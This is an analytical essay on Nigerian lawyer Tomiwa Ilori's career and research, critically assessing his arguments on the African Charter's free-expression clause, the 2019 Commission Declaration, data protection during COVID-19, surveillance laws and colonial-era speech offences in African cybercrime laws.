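# Tomiwa Ilori on AI Governance and Human Rights in Africa

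## Tomiwa Ilori's career and the African human rights system

Tomiwa Ilori is a Nigerian lawyer who researches how African governments and technology companies treat people's rights online. He has written about data protection (including a survey of African laws around the time of COVID-19), speech offences, internet shutdowns and artificial intelligence. Nearly all of this work relies on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty, and on the decisions and declarations that interpret it. The strength of his arguments therefore depends on how that system works and how much of it is binding on states.

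### Career

Ilori studied law at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria and then attended the Nigerian Law School in Lagos. Before his postgraduate study, he worked as a programme assistant for technology policy at Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian digital rights organisation, and as a legal officer at Main One Cable Company, according to *Oluwatomiwa Timothy Ilori*, an alumni profile from the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria. At Paradigm Initiative he gave legal support on the Digital Rights and Freedom Bill, which would set out Nigerians' online rights in a single statute. CIPESA, a research and advocacy group on internet policy in eastern and southern Africa, calls it the first digital rights legislation in Africa, although it was still a bill when Ilori worked on it.

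CIPESA later took him on as a fellow during his master's degree in human rights and democratisation, under a partnership with Makerere University in Uganda and the Centre for Human Rights at Pretoria. These profiles don't give dates for the early steps, but in December 2019 Ilori signed *A socio-legal analysis of Nigeria's Protection from Internet Falsehoods* as a researcher and alumni coordinator at the Pretoria centre. He received his doctorate there in 2022. Magnus Killander and Jay Aronson supervised his thesis, *A rights-respecting approach to preventing online harms, protecting online expression*, which deals with Nigeria and South Africa.

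Ilori then became a postdoctoral fellow at the same centre. He was still listed as a fellow there in April 2024 on *A Postcolonial Legal Critique of Online Expression in Africa* (2024), in which he argues that colonial speech offences survive in the laws African governments now apply online.

After the fellowship he left Pretoria. HURIDOCS, which builds information tools for human rights groups, hosted him as a senior fellow of the Open Technology Fund, which supports work against internet censorship and surveillance. He studied how human rights defenders in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya, Senegal and Zimbabwe use digital security tools. He also advised the UN human rights office's B-Tech Africa Project, which tries to get technology companies to apply the UN's principles on business and human rights. He held both positions when David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation,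 an American digital rights group, interviewed him. He spoke of the Nairobi protests of June 2024 as very recent in that interview, so the posts overlapped in or soon after mid-2024.

He is now a senior researcher in the Technology, Rights and Investigations Division at Human Rights Watch, according to its staff page, *Tomiwa Ilori*. The page lists the UN consultancy and the fellowship as earlier roles but gives no starting date for his current one. He is still often described as a postdoctoral fellow at Pretoria, including on the staff page of the university's Centre for Human Rights, *Dr Tomiwa Ilori*, and in his author profiles at The Conversation and the Berggruen Institute. These three pages are several jobs out of date. His academic articles come from his Pretoria years, so they shouldn't be taken as positions of Human Rights Watch, and in the interview with Greene he spoke for himself,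 not for the UN.

### The African Charter and the African Commission

The Organisation of African Unity, the forerunner of the African Union, adopted the African Charter in 1981. A state that ratifies the Charter is legally bound by it, and some states have also made it part of their domestic law. Nigeria's *African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (Ratification and Enforcement) Act* (1983) gave the Charter's provisions the force of law, so Nigerians can rely on them in Nigerian courts.

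The Charter also set up the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights to promote and interpret it. People and organisations can bring complaints, known as communications, to the Commission once they have tried the domestic courts or can show that doing so would be pointless. The Commission then decides whether the state has violated the Charter, but it cannot enforce its decisions. For example, it ended a 1999 decision against Nigeria by inviting the government to take the necessary steps. Article 62 of the Charter also requires states to report periodically on what they have done to give effect to the rights it guarantees.

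Article 45 is the provision that matters most for Ilori. It lists, among the tasks of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, making principles and rules "upon which African States may base their legislation", in the words of the introduction to the Commission's *Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (2019). The Commission uses this power to issue soft law, meaning resolutions, declarations and guidelines that, as the word "may" suggests, guide states without binding them as a treaty does. Examples include its model law on access to information (2013), its guidelines on access to information in elections (2017) and Resolution 473, its 2021 call for a study of artificial intelligence and human rights.

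The 2019 Declaration shows how such a text comes about. A 2012 resolution called on the Commission to add access to information to its 2002 declaration, and two more in 2016 ordered a revision and asked that it take the internet into account. (Ilori's article says the Commission revised the text in 2012, but the preamble records only a decision to do so.) The Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information, an expert post the Commission created in 2004, led the work with a drafting team of fifteen, which met in Nouakchott, Mombasa and Pretoria. In May and June 2019 the Commission put out a public call for comments and wrote separately to every state party. Workshops in Maputo, Windhoek and Banjul followed, and the Commission adopted the text at its October–November 2019 session. Governments had several chances to object, but they never signed or ratified anything.

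A 2025 opinion piece in TimesLIVE describes a recommendation that the Special Rapporteur draw up new guidelines with all interested parties. It also describes demands that technology companies assess their effect on human rights and moderate content in African languages.

A state that ignores a soft-law declaration has not broken a treaty by that fact alone. But if the declaration spells out what a treaty article already requires, the state may well be in breach of that article. Judges can also draw on the declaration, and campaigners can measure a bill against it. In his thesis, Ilori argues that new rules on online harms should start as soft law and only later become hard law, which is binding. One advantage of this order is that a badly drafted guideline does less damage than a badly drafted criminal statute. The drawback is that, until the rules become binding, a person whose rights are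 violated has little to enforce.

### Article 9 and the words "within the law"

Article 9 of the Charter gives everyone the right to receive information and "the right to express and disseminate his opinions within the law". Lawyers call a phrase like "within the law" a clawback clause, because it seems to take back the right that the rest of the sentence grants. If "law" means any statute a government passes, then a government can restrict any opinion by passing a statute against it. Ilori notes that many states read the article this way, and he cites the political scientist Claude Welch, who in 1998 judged it the weakest guarantee of free expression in any major human rights document.

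Nigeria's military government openly argued before the African Commission that "within the law" had to mean the current law of Nigeria, not the Nigerian constitution or an international standard. The dispute concerned three decrees, issued in 1994, that banned more than a dozen newspapers and magazines from three publishing houses. Armed police and security agents had already sealed the premises. Two courts in Lagos had ruled for the publishers and awarded damages, but the government never paid, and the security men left for a few weeks and came back. The decrees also barred courts from hearing any challenge to them.

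The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had already rejected the substance of this argument in *Media Rights Agenda v. Nigeria* (1998), a case about earlier decrees that banned some newspapers and made the others register with a board that had unlimited discretion. It held that international standards must always prevail over national law that contradicts them. A year later, in *Constitutional Rights Project, Civil Liberties Organisation and Media Rights Agenda v. Nigeria* (1999), it explained more fully that if national law could set aside a right that a treaty guarantees, there would be no point in writing treaties. In a later case on Zimbabwe's information and privacy statute (AIPPA), the Commission added a practical objection that every state would end up with its own level of protection, causing interpretive "chaos".

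Ilori sums up these rulings by saying that "law" in the Charter means international law, not domestic law. This is fair as shorthand but can mislead. The Commission accepted that a state may restrict opinions by law, which in practice will be domestic law, but it denied that having a statute is enough. The restriction must also be valid under international law.

His reading of principle 4 of the 2019 Declaration has a similar problem. He takes it to mean that international law prevails whenever it conflicts with national law, but under the principle, the provision most favourable to the exercise of the right prevails. The result is usually the same, but where a national constitution protects speech more generously than the treaties do, the constitution should prevail.

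### The three-part test

If a statute alone is not enough, a state needs to know what would be. The answer in principle 9 of the 2019 Declaration is a test with three parts, familiar from human rights law elsewhere:

- The limit must be set by law. The law has to be clear, precise, accessible and foreseeable in its effects, with independent oversight and a right of appeal to the courts.
- It must serve a legitimate aim, which means protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order or public health.
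- It must be necessary and proportionate. There has to be a pressing need, a direct link between the expression and the harm, no milder way of achieving the aim, and a benefit that outweighs the damage to expression, counting the penalty as part of the damage.

Ilori stressed to Greene that a restriction has to pass all three parts of the test. A disproportionate restriction fails even if the statute behind it is clear. Some UN documents list necessity and proportionality separately, which makes four parts, but the content is essentially the same.

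The Nigerian newspaper bans illustrate the test, although the Commission decided the case twenty years before it wrote principle 9 and relied on the Charter's own wording. The government had written decrees, but they named particular publications, which the Commission thought carried a serious danger of discrimination, and they barred court challenges, so they would fail the first part of the test today. The government cited public morality, public safety and the public interest as its aims. It produced no concrete evidence, and the Commission concluded that it had failed to show any motive beyond the papers' criticism of the government. The bans would have failed on necessity in any case, since a newspaper that commits libel can be sued and can defend itself. The Commission called closing it down altogether "disproportionate and not necessary".

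For the second part, the 1999 decision took its list of permissible aims from article 27(2) of the Charter, which covers the rights of others, collective security, morality and common interest. Principle 9 protects speech better because it leaves out morality and common interest, the two vaguest items. But a government defending a morality statute will certainly point out that the longer list is in the treaty and the shorter one is in soft law.

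### Is the 2019 Declaration "near-binding"?

The Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria, called the adoption of the 2019 Declaration a landmark. Its 43 principles go well beyond the two sentences of article 9. Under them, states should repeal the offences of sedition, insult and false news, not disrupt internet access, pass data protection laws, and make sure that the artificial intelligence online platforms use is compatible with human rights. Ilori relies on the Declaration throughout his work, and in his 2024 article he calls it the most "direct and near-binding" instrument on online expression in Africa.

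He calls it "direct" because it draws on the Charter itself, chiefly on article 9 for the right, article 45 for the power to set norms, and article 60 for the link to international human rights law. That description is sound. "Near-binding" is a larger claim, which he bases on how the Declaration provides for its own implementation. Under Principle 43, states are to adopt legislative and other measures to give effect to the Declaration, and to describe those measures in the periodic reports that article 62 of the Charter requires. On this view, most soft law depends on states taking an interest, whereas the Declaration requires them to report on what they have done.

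The argument is weaker than it looks. Article 62 binds states to report on the rights in the Charter. The instruction to report on the Declaration as well comes from principle 43, which is part of the Declaration and no more binding than the rest of it, even though it says "shall". The Commission does not claim that the Declaration is binding. The introduction places the Declaration in its "soft-law corpus", and an online library of the African Commission's documents files it under a Portuguese heading that means "non-binding instruments". Ilori goes further when he says the Declaration is best understood as providing amendments to the right in the Charter, since amending the treaty is a matter for the states that are party to it.

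Article 9 of the Charter provides a better argument for something close to his conclusion. Where the Declaration restates the Commission's earlier interpretation of that article, as with the three-part test, a state that disregards it is probably violating the Charter, which is binding. A state can more plausibly say that it never agreed to the parts that are new, such as those on artificial intelligence. The label therefore fits some principles much better than others, and "authoritative but not binding" would be a safer description of the whole Declaration. Governments can also ignore binding law. Nigeria had made the Charter part of its own law eleven years before it banned the newspapers, and its government ignored both the Charter and the judges who ruled for the publishers.

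Courts may do more to give the Declaration effect than its reporting clause does. In August 2026 Media Rights Agenda, one of the groups behind the Nigerian cases of the 1990s, reported a judgment from the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. A journalist had claimed that police assaulted him and seized his phone while he was covering a protest in 2024. According to allAfrica's *Jide Oyekunle Had Claimed That His Human Rights Were Violated* (2026), the court held that access to the internet is part of freedom of expression and necessary for the exercise of other rights. Under Principle 37 of the Declaration, states should recognise almost exactly this. The resemblance does not prove that the judges relied on the Declaration, but their judgment, unlike the Declaration, binds Nigeria.

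## Data protection law before and during COVID-19

A data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, such as phone numbers, medical records and fingerprints. An organisation needs a lawful reason to collect the data, such as the person's consent or a legal duty. It should collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure and not reuse it for an unrelated purpose. For example, a clinic that takes a patient's phone number to send a test result can't sell the number to an advertiser. People can ask to see the data held on them and have mistakes corrected. A public regulator, called a data protection authority, investigates complaints and penalises offenders.

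Newer laws often add other duties. Breach notification requires an organisation to report a leak to the regulator, and sometimes to the people affected. An impact assessment requires it to study the risks before it begins risky processing, and privacy by design requires it to build safeguards into a system from the start.

### Ilori's 2020 survey

In the first months of the pandemic, Ilori compared the data protection laws of eight countries in *Data protection in Africa and the COVID-19 pandemic*. He wrote the paper for the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms, a non-binding civil society charter separate from the African Commission's 2019 Declaration. He chose the countries based on their languages and legal systems, taking two each from west, east, north and southern Africa and none from central Africa.

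He reports that 28 of Africa's 55 states had a data protection law and that 15 of the 28 had set up an authority to enforce it. He cites a 2018 Quartz article and an online repository of laws here, so the figures may already have been a little old. His findings for the eight countries include the following:

| Country | Law | In force in 2020 | Breach notification | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
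| Senegal | 2008 act | Yes | No | No |
| Nigeria | 2019 regulation | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | 2019 act | Not yet enforced | Yes | Yes |
| Uganda | 2019 act | Not yet enforced | Yes | No |
| Morocco | Law 09-08 | Yes | No | No |
| Tunisia | 2004 act | Yes, for private bodies only | No | No |
| South Africa | 2013 act | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Mauritius | 2017 act | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ilori omits Nigeria from a second list of countries without breach notification, probably because a draft framework that Nigeria had not adopted provided for notification. He also says only Kenya and Mauritius required impact assessments, but leaves South Africa off his list of countries that did not require them.

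All eight countries in the sample had some kind of data protection law, unlike Tanzania, Sudan, Ethiopia, Libya and Djibouti, which Ilori lists as having none. Only Kenya's law, the most modern of the eight, required privacy by design, but Kenya had not yet appointed a commissioner to enforce it. Tunisia's law placed no obligations on public bodies. Ilori compares what the statutes contain and, apart from a few examples, doesn't measure how well countries enforced them.

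### Regulators tied to the executive

The first weakness Ilori discusses is that many regulators depend on the government. Governments hold a lot of personal data, so a regulator must be able to act against ministries as well as companies.

Nigeria's data protection regulator was the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), a government agency with members of the executive on its board. In July 2019, NITDA announced that it was investigating the Nigeria Immigration Service for exposing a citizen's passport page on Twitter. Almost a year later, it had neither issued a sanction nor updated the public on the case. This is the paper's best evidence that a regulator inside the executive will not punish the state, although Ilori puts it in a footnote. But it is only one case, and NITDA may have lacked the staff or skills to act, a problem Ilori discusses separately.

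In Mauritius, the data protection authority depended on the Prime Minister's Office materially and institutionally, and it could not fine offenders. These are two separate problems, though Ilori treats them as one. An independent authority would still be weak if it could not issue fines, and one with strong powers might hesitate to use them against the office that supports it.

### The Malabo Convention and other regional rules

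Ilori takes the standard that Nigeria failed to meet from article 11 of the Malabo Convention, the African Union's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection, which bars members of a government from sitting on the data protection authority. But Nigeria had not signed the treaty, which was not yet in force because it had fewer than the fifteen ratifications it needed. Ilori counted five, using a list from June 2019. A later list from the African Union (2024) shows that Rwanda, Mozambique and Angola had also ratified it by the time the pandemic began.

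The 2010 data protection act of ECOWAS, to which Nigeria belongs, is a stronger source for the same point about independence, and Ilori cites it in a footnote. Elsewhere, Ilori quotes two scholars who considered it the only binding regional data protection agreement in force in Africa. The southern African bloc, SADC, has a model law that states can choose whether to adopt, and the East African Community has a framework to guide national legislation.

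The Malabo Convention took effect in June 2023, a month after Mauritania deposited the fifteenth ratification. By July 2024 it had sixteen parties, including only two of Ilori's eight countries, Senegal and Mauritius. Nigeria, South Africa and Tunisia had signed without ratifying, and Kenya, Uganda and Morocco had done neither. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) points out that Nigeria helped lead the work on the UN treaty but has not ratified the African one. According to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026), the Democratic Republic of Congo, Madagascar and Lesotho have since ratified the Malabo Convention, which would bring the total to at least nineteen. Ilori had proposed ratifying Malabo or a regional instrument as the minimum for harmonising African laws, but most African countries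 have yet to ratify Malabo.

### What governments did with data in the pandemic

When Ilori was writing, 45 African countries had introduced legal measures against COVID-19 and 37 had limited human rights in some way. Eighteen had declared a state of emergency, and he counts only seven of those as having a data protection law in force. That count may be too high, because it includes Botswana, whose law he says elsewhere might not have taken effect.

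Regulators in South Africa, Mali, Senegal, Mauritius, Morocco, Tunisia, Burkina Faso and Nigeria issued guidance or statements. The common minimum was that organisations should process data lawfully and for the purpose of fighting the virus, keep it secure and document what they did with it. Organisations could keep the data after the pandemic only for research, statistics or history. They could use it for another purpose if necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat to public safety or health.

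South Africa's regulator allowed telecoms companies to give the government location data from people's phones, and the government used such data for contact tracing. Ilori reads the regulator's guidance as even permitting mass surveillance of people's locations if the data was anonymised or de-identified. In Nigeria, the press reported that state governors were working with a telecoms company. The communications minister reportedly planned to mine SIM card records and biometric bank verification numbers to identify vulnerable people. NITDA said vital and public interests justified the data collection, but it had not issued comprehensive guidance.

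Ilori writes in his introduction that the pandemic made the defects in data protection law worse, but in his conclusion he says more cautiously that it "may exacerbate the existing gaps". The evidence supports the cautious version. The old statutes, missing regulators and stalled Immigration Service case all came before the virus. His material from 2020 is mostly official guidance, press reports of government plans, and fears that governments would keep the data or use it for surveillance. He also reports killings and brutality by forces enforcing limits on gatherings in Malawi, Kenya, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Rwanda, but these harms, though serious, did not come from the misuse of data.

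The pandemic plausibly raised the risk to privacy, since more sensitive data was passing through the same weak systems. Showing that it caused harm would require knowing whether governments deleted the data afterwards and whether officials used it for anything else, which Ilori couldn't have known in the spring of 2020.

### His remedies and what has happened since

Ilori wanted countries without a data protection law to pass one and countries with old laws to update them. He also wanted regulators to be independent and to work together across borders, for example through joint investigations. To protect regulators from unwilling governments, he suggested that they fund themselves partly with the money they raise by enforcing the law and share staff with research institutions. He proposed committees of government, business, civil society and researchers to oversee the use of data together.

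Ilori doesn't discuss one drawback of the funding idea. A regulator funded by fines has a reason to pursue companies that can pay and to leave ministries alone, although his argument about independence mostly concerns ministries.

The number of laws has risen quickly. Raji, Wilder and colleagues (2025) put it at about 38 in *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws*. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard from a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, lists 44 countries with laws and 37 with working authorities as of April 2026. Its figures are slightly inconsistent, since it covers 54 countries and lists only seven without a general law. Djibouti, one of the countries Ilori listed as having no law, passed one in June 2025, according to MyJoyOnline.

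Kenya and Uganda now have active regulators. Kenya's regulator has ruled against a microfinance bank for publishing a former employee's image without a lawful basis, according to Tech Hive Advisory. But the High Court, rather than the regulator, ruled in favour of a Kenyan who challenged the retention of his fingerprints and criminal record for 20 years over an alleged offence as a minor.

Nigeria is the closest test of Ilori's proposals because it passed a full statute, the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023*. Organisations must now report a breach to the new Nigeria Data Protection Commission within 72 hours if it is likely to put people's rights at risk. They must also assess high-risk processing in advance. The fees and fines the Commission collects go into its own fund, much as Ilori had suggested.

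Section 7 declares the Commission independent, but the President appoints its head and most of its council on the minister's recommendation. The President can also remove council members on the minister's recommendation if keeping them is "not in the interest of the Commission or the public". Two ministries, the central bank and a law enforcement agency have seats on the council, so the problem Ilori saw in NITDA's board remains. CIPIT's *Safeguarding the New Oil* contrasts this appointment process with Kenya's, where the Public Service Commission runs the recruitment and parliament has to approve the President's choice.

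Civil society has no reserved seat on the Nigerian council. TechEconomy's *Nigeria Data Protection Commission* (2023) reported that Gbénga Ṣẹ̀san, who heads Ilori's former employer Paradigm Initiative, called government agencies the country's biggest violators of data rights. In early 2026 the Commission was investigating breaches involving government institutions, according to Tech Hive Advisory. Whether it penalises any of them will be better evidence of its independence than section 7 is.

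The Act would also leave important gaps in another pandemic. A public authority fighting a national health emergency would still need a lawful basis for using data and would have to report breaches. But section 3 exempts it from the duties to tell people how it will use their data and to carry out an impact assessment, and lifts the special restrictions on sensitive data. These exemptions cover much of what worried Ilori in 2020. The Commission can issue a guidance notice if it thinks the authority is breaking the basic principles.

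His other remedies are still under discussion. Regulators from 24 countries have adopted a joint roadmap for 2026 to 2030, according to We Are Tech Africa's *African Privacy Regulators Target AI and Cybersecurity*. In September 2026 the chair of the Senegalese parliament's law committee was still asking for stronger means for the continent's authorities, as allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reported. Two months later Nigeria's data protection commissioner said the work would be "absolutely impossible" without partners, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Civil society may struggle to play the part Ilori gives it. In Malawi, a lack of money and technical knowledge limits its work on digital rights, according to research by Kainja summarised in the African Human Rights Law Journal's *Special focus editorial 2025*.

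### Privacy and communication surveillance

The African Charter names no right to privacy, so Ilori has to derive one. In the 2020 paper he does this through the 2019 Declaration, which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights based on the Charter. Principle 40 recognises a right to privacy, including confidential communications and the protection of personal information. Principle 41 restricts surveillance, and under principle 42 states should pass data protection laws with independent oversight. (When Ilori describes the rules on surveillance and data protection laws, he numbers them 40 and 41, one too low.)

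He gives a fuller argument in *Framing a human rights approach to communication surveillance laws* (2021), an article in the African Human Rights Yearbook. He uses article 60 of the Charter to bring in article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. He also cites privacy provisions in the African charters on children and young people. This argument is stronger than relying on the Declaration alone, because article 17 directly binds every state that has ratified the Covenant. The Charter doesn't bind Morocco, which Ilori notes had not ratified it, although in 2020 he had written that all African countries were parties.

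The article tests interception laws in Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda against principle 41. Under that principle, surveillance must be targeted, and an independent judge must authorise it in advance. The state must later notify the person it watched, and an independent body must oversee the system. Ilori adds thirteen more detailed principles from two civil society groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Article 19.

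He concludes that all three countries fail:

- Nigeria relies mainly on regulations that its telecoms regulator issued in 2019, not on an act of parliament. They require a judge's approval, though sometimes only after the fact, and provide a remedy. But law enforcement reports to the Attorney General, a member of the executive, and telecoms companies must be able to intercept and decrypt messages.
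- South Africa's 2002 act had already failed in court. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled for the amaBhungane Centre for Investigative Journalism, whose manager, Sam Sole, had been under state surveillance. The court found, among other defects, that the act did not provide for notifying people afterwards or protect the independence of the judge who approved requests. Ilori argues that the court should also have dealt with the lack of a remedy and the use of illegally intercepted material as evidence.
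- Uganda's 2010 act meets only two of the seven requirements he sets for a sufficiently clear law. A judge must approve surveillance in advance, but the act provides no notification, effective remedy or public oversight.

Ilori's verdict is harsher than principle 41 alone justifies. He cites paragraphs 4, 5 and 6 of the principle, which has only three paragraphs. Some of his requirements, such as excluding illegally obtained evidence, come from the civil society principles, which do not bind states. His objection to compulsory decryption is sound, but it belongs under principle 40, which covers encryption. He also treats partial compliance as failure, so Nigeria gets the same overall verdict as Uganda despite meeting many more of the requirements. His main criticisms still hold, since principle 41 itself provides for notification and independent oversight.

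Ilori recommends a detailed African model law or guidelines, reform of national laws, and training for judges, legislators and officials. Roberts (2021), in *Surveillance laws are failing to protect privacy rights*, gives reason to doubt this would be enough. His review of six countries, including Nigeria and South Africa, found governments deliberately using unclear laws or ignoring the law altogether. Better drafting could help with unclear laws but would do little about officials who ignore the law, and training only helps if they break it because they don't understand it.

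## Colonial speech offences, cybercrime laws and internet shutdowns

Surveillance laws fail partly because officials ignore them, but police who arrest government critics are often applying speech laws as written. In his 2024 article in the *Journal of African Law*, Ilori traces many of these speech laws to colonial rule.

### From colonial codes to cybercrime laws

His argument has five steps:

1. Several African societies had traditions of open debate before colonial rule, so free expression is not a western import.
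2. Colonial governments suppressed dissent through criminal codes. The offences included sedition (stirring up hostility to the government), insult, criminal defamation, blasphemy, and publishing false news likely to cause fear and alarm.
3. Independence gave African states the chance to write their own laws, but most kept these offences.
4. Governments then put the same offences, in new wording, into laws on cybercrime and electronic communications.
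5. Social media companies remove posts that break "local law", and don't necessarily check whether that law meets human rights standards.

As a result, he argues, governments now police the internet with offences that colonial officials wrote to protect their own rule.

Nigeria's old and new offences match closely. Its criminal codes punish false information, insult and defamation, and Ilori finds all three in section 24 of the 2015 Cybercrimes Act. That section originally covered "grossly offensive, indecent, obscene, menacing, or false" messages sent to cause annoyance, insult or needless anxiety, according to Global Voices' *How censorship is limiting digital development in Nigeria* (2025). But its wording closely follows section 127 of Britain's Communications Act 2003, not the colonial codes. Nigerian legislators seem to have borrowed it by choice, 55 years after independence.

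Ilori treats section 76 of Ghana's Electronic Communications Act 2008 as a continuation of an offence in the Criminal Code of 1960, and says section 76 is contrary to international law. The Code makes it an offence to publish a statement likely to alarm the public or disturb the peace, if the publisher knows or has reason to believe that it is false. Section 76 makes it an offence to send a false or misleading electronic message that is likely to endanger someone's safety or hamper a life-saving service.

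The two are related, but section 76 is narrower because it does not cover rumours that merely alarm people. Under the three-part test, most states could justify punishing a hoax call that diverts an ambulance. The greater risk is that the police will stretch "safety" to cover political rumours. Ghana had been independent for three years when it passed the 1960 code, although much of its content came from colonial law.

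The step about social media companies has the least evidence. Ilori quotes Facebook's policy of making content unavailable in countries where it finds the content illegal, but he doesn't count the posts that companies have removed under these offences. In *How social media companies help African governments abuse “disinformation laws”* (2021), he had described platforms as alternating between ignoring online harms and cracking down broadly on users.

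Companies also choose which local laws to respect. During South Africa's 2024 elections, the Legal Resources Centre asked Meta, Google and TikTok for their action plans. The Mail & Guardian reported that all three refused, claiming that South African information laws didn't apply to them. They may be more willing to obey a law that requires them to remove a single post than one that requires them to disclose how they work.

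### Digital colonialism and data colonialism

Ilori uses "digital colonialism" to mean the colonial influence on cybercrime laws that limit online speech. Most writers use the term differently. Coleman's *Digital Colonialism* (2019) describes a new "Scramble for Africa" in which western technology companies build networks and platforms to extract people's data, much as colonial powers built railways to carry away raw materials. Ilori calls this extraction "data colonialism".

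African governments are responsible for the speech offences they wrote or kept, and their parliaments can repeal them. Data extraction by foreign companies is harder to stop through legislation. Coleman argues that even strong data protection laws leave loopholes, including weak penalties, uninformed consent and the limited reach of national law.

A drawback of Ilori's term "digital colonialism" is that it leads readers to expect a foreign culprit, when the people making the arrests in his examples work for African governments. He accepts that colonialism "cannot be solely blamed", because those governments have adapted the laws for their own purposes.

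### Three classes of legal system

Ilori sorts countries by how colonial law reached them and what they did with it:

- Linear systems took their speech offences directly from colonial law and still have them. He names Kenya, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda.
- Semi-linear systems either never received colonial codes or later revised them, but still show their influence. He names Ethiopia and Ghana.
- Non-linear systems had colonial laws but have reformed them or shown signs of doing so. He names South Africa.

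These classes fit the individual countries poorly. For Kenya, his main linear example, he lists seven sections of the Penal Code, but Parliament had repealed two of them, on sedition, in 1997. In 2017 the High Court struck down two more, section 132 on undermining a public officer's authority in *Robert Alai v Attorney General* and section 194 on criminal defamation in *Jacqueline Okuta v Attorney General*.

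Nigeria also shows signs of reform. Lagos, Edo and Ekiti states have repealed criminal libel, and the Court of Appeal denounced the sedition law as incompatible with democracy, according to allAfrica's *'End Digital Repression Now', Falana Tells Govt, Governors, First Ladies*. If such signs are enough to make a system non-linear, both Kenya and Nigeria qualify.

South Africa fits its class less well than it first appears. Ilori writes that defamation there was largely a civil matter even under apartheid, citing one book from 2008. Prosecutors may have rarely used the criminal offence, but it existed. In *Hoho v The State* (2008), the Supreme Court of Appeal held that criminal defamation was still part of South African law and was constitutional. Parliament's repeal took effect only in April 2024, the month Ilori's article appeared. Ghana, which he ranks as less reformed, had repealed its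 criminal libel law in 2001. Defamation is also a poor measure of free speech under apartheid, since the government could ban newspapers and people under its security laws.

Ethiopia is the hardest case for the theory. Ilori says that colonial legal structures heavily influenced the country even though it was not colonised, and he cites its 1957 Penal Code. Italy occupied Ethiopia from 1936 to 1941, but Emperor Haile Selassie's government chose the Swiss jurist who drafted the code, Jean Graven, and Ethiopia replaced the code in 2004. Calling this code colonial would stretch the term to cover almost any borrowing from European law.

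Ethiopia's government wrote its 2020 law on hate speech and disinformation in response to social media. The authorities have used it in cases involving journalists and opposition-linked figures, according to a CIPESA brief on cybercrime laws (2026).

Colonial rule explains the wording of many of these offences and why they are so similar in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria. It doesn't explain why Ghana dropped criminal libel and other countries didn't, or why governments still use these laws sixty years later. They probably do so because the laws are useful to whoever is in power. Arewa (2023), in *Colonialism and Africa’s Future Paths*, makes the broader and more defensible claim that laws and institutions built under colonial rule still affect how African countries make law for digital technology.

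Ilori's examples also leave out the former French and Portuguese colonies, so the theory is untested in much of the continent.

### Free expression before colonial rule

Ilori begins his argument with African traditions of free expression, which would answer a government that dismissed it as foreign. He describes public debate among the Ga-Dangme and the Akan of present-day Ghana, Somali law based on reason and conscience, and Bantu hearings in southern Africa where both sides spoke freely. Yoruba communities, he writes, banished kings who misused their power. He also told Greene a Yoruba proverb that roughly means nobody has the right to stop a bell from making a sound.

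The evidence is fairly thin. Ilori says the few societies he picked don't represent the rest. He relies mostly on general histories, and for one claim about southern African Bantu societies he cites a book on the Tiv, who live in central Nigeria. People could also be allowed to speak at an assembly without being legally protected if they attacked a ruler. But his case against sedition laws doesn't depend on this history, because those laws would conflict with the African Charter whatever precolonial kingdoms allowed.

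Ayalew (2024), in *A Third-World Critique of the Human Rights-Based Approach to Content Moderation*, starts from a similar view of African societies but takes it in another direction. Ilori compares African practice with five western justifications of free speech, such as truth and democracy, and finds that they mostly agree. Ayalew thinks the differences matter more, and makes three objections to the way platforms use human rights law:

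- It treats the individual as the main holder of rights and gives little weight to communities.
- Companies overlook African law. Meta's human rights policy names the main UN instruments but not the African Charter.
- Platforms lack moderators and even published rules in most African languages.

Ayalew wants moderators to weigh collective rights, the duties in articles 27 to 29 of the Charter, and a post's effect on the community. The complaints about African law and languages are well founded, and Ilori likewise says African countries have little say in platform rules. A company could address both complaints while still treating rights as individual.

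The proposal on duties is riskier. Article 27 mentions morality and the common interest, and a government could use either against a critic as easily as it uses sedition laws. Ayalew admits that the approach's exact contours "seem broad" and gives no example of a post that moderators would treat differently under it. Ilori also accepts that speech may be limited when it harms the community, but he wants international standards to define the harm.

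### Repeal and the state of the laws in 2026

Ilori wants governments to repeal the old offences and amend the newer laws that repeat them. Under principle 22 of the 2019 Declaration, states should also make these repeals, deal with defamation through civil law and stop jailing people for it. Since governments have failed to do this alone, he wants them to work with UN and African Union human rights bodies, civil society and national human rights institutions. He prefers to address misinformation outside the criminal law, and told Greene that digital literacy, fact-checking and labels on posts would achieve more than arrests.

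Judges have forced much of the change so far. CIPESA reports that in 2026 Uganda's Constitutional Court struck down offences of communication that "ridicules", "demeans" or "promotes hostility" because they were too vague. The court also struck down criminal libel, reasoning that a civil claim is a milder way to protect a reputation. That year, Kenya's Court of Appeal struck down the false-publication offences in the 2018 cybercrime act. It reasoned that a ban on falsehood could catch people who innocently share a mistake, and that the truth is often disputed.

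The ECOWAS Court, a regional court, ruled against Nigeria in 2022, calling section 24 arbitrary and repressive, and Nigerian legislators amended the section in February 2024. According to Global Voices, it now covers only pornographic messages and knowingly false ones meant to cause a breakdown of law and order or threaten life.

The arrests have continued. According to CIPESA, police held the investigative journalist Daniel Ojukwu in May 2024 and moved him to another state without a lawyer or formal charges, and two people in Kano were later detained over Facebook posts about public works. In December 2025 a rights group and the Nigerian Guild of Editors were still complaining that officials used the act to intimidate journalists, according to allAfrica's *Serap, Editors Decry Widespread Use of Cybercrime Act to Harass Journalists, Activists* (2025).

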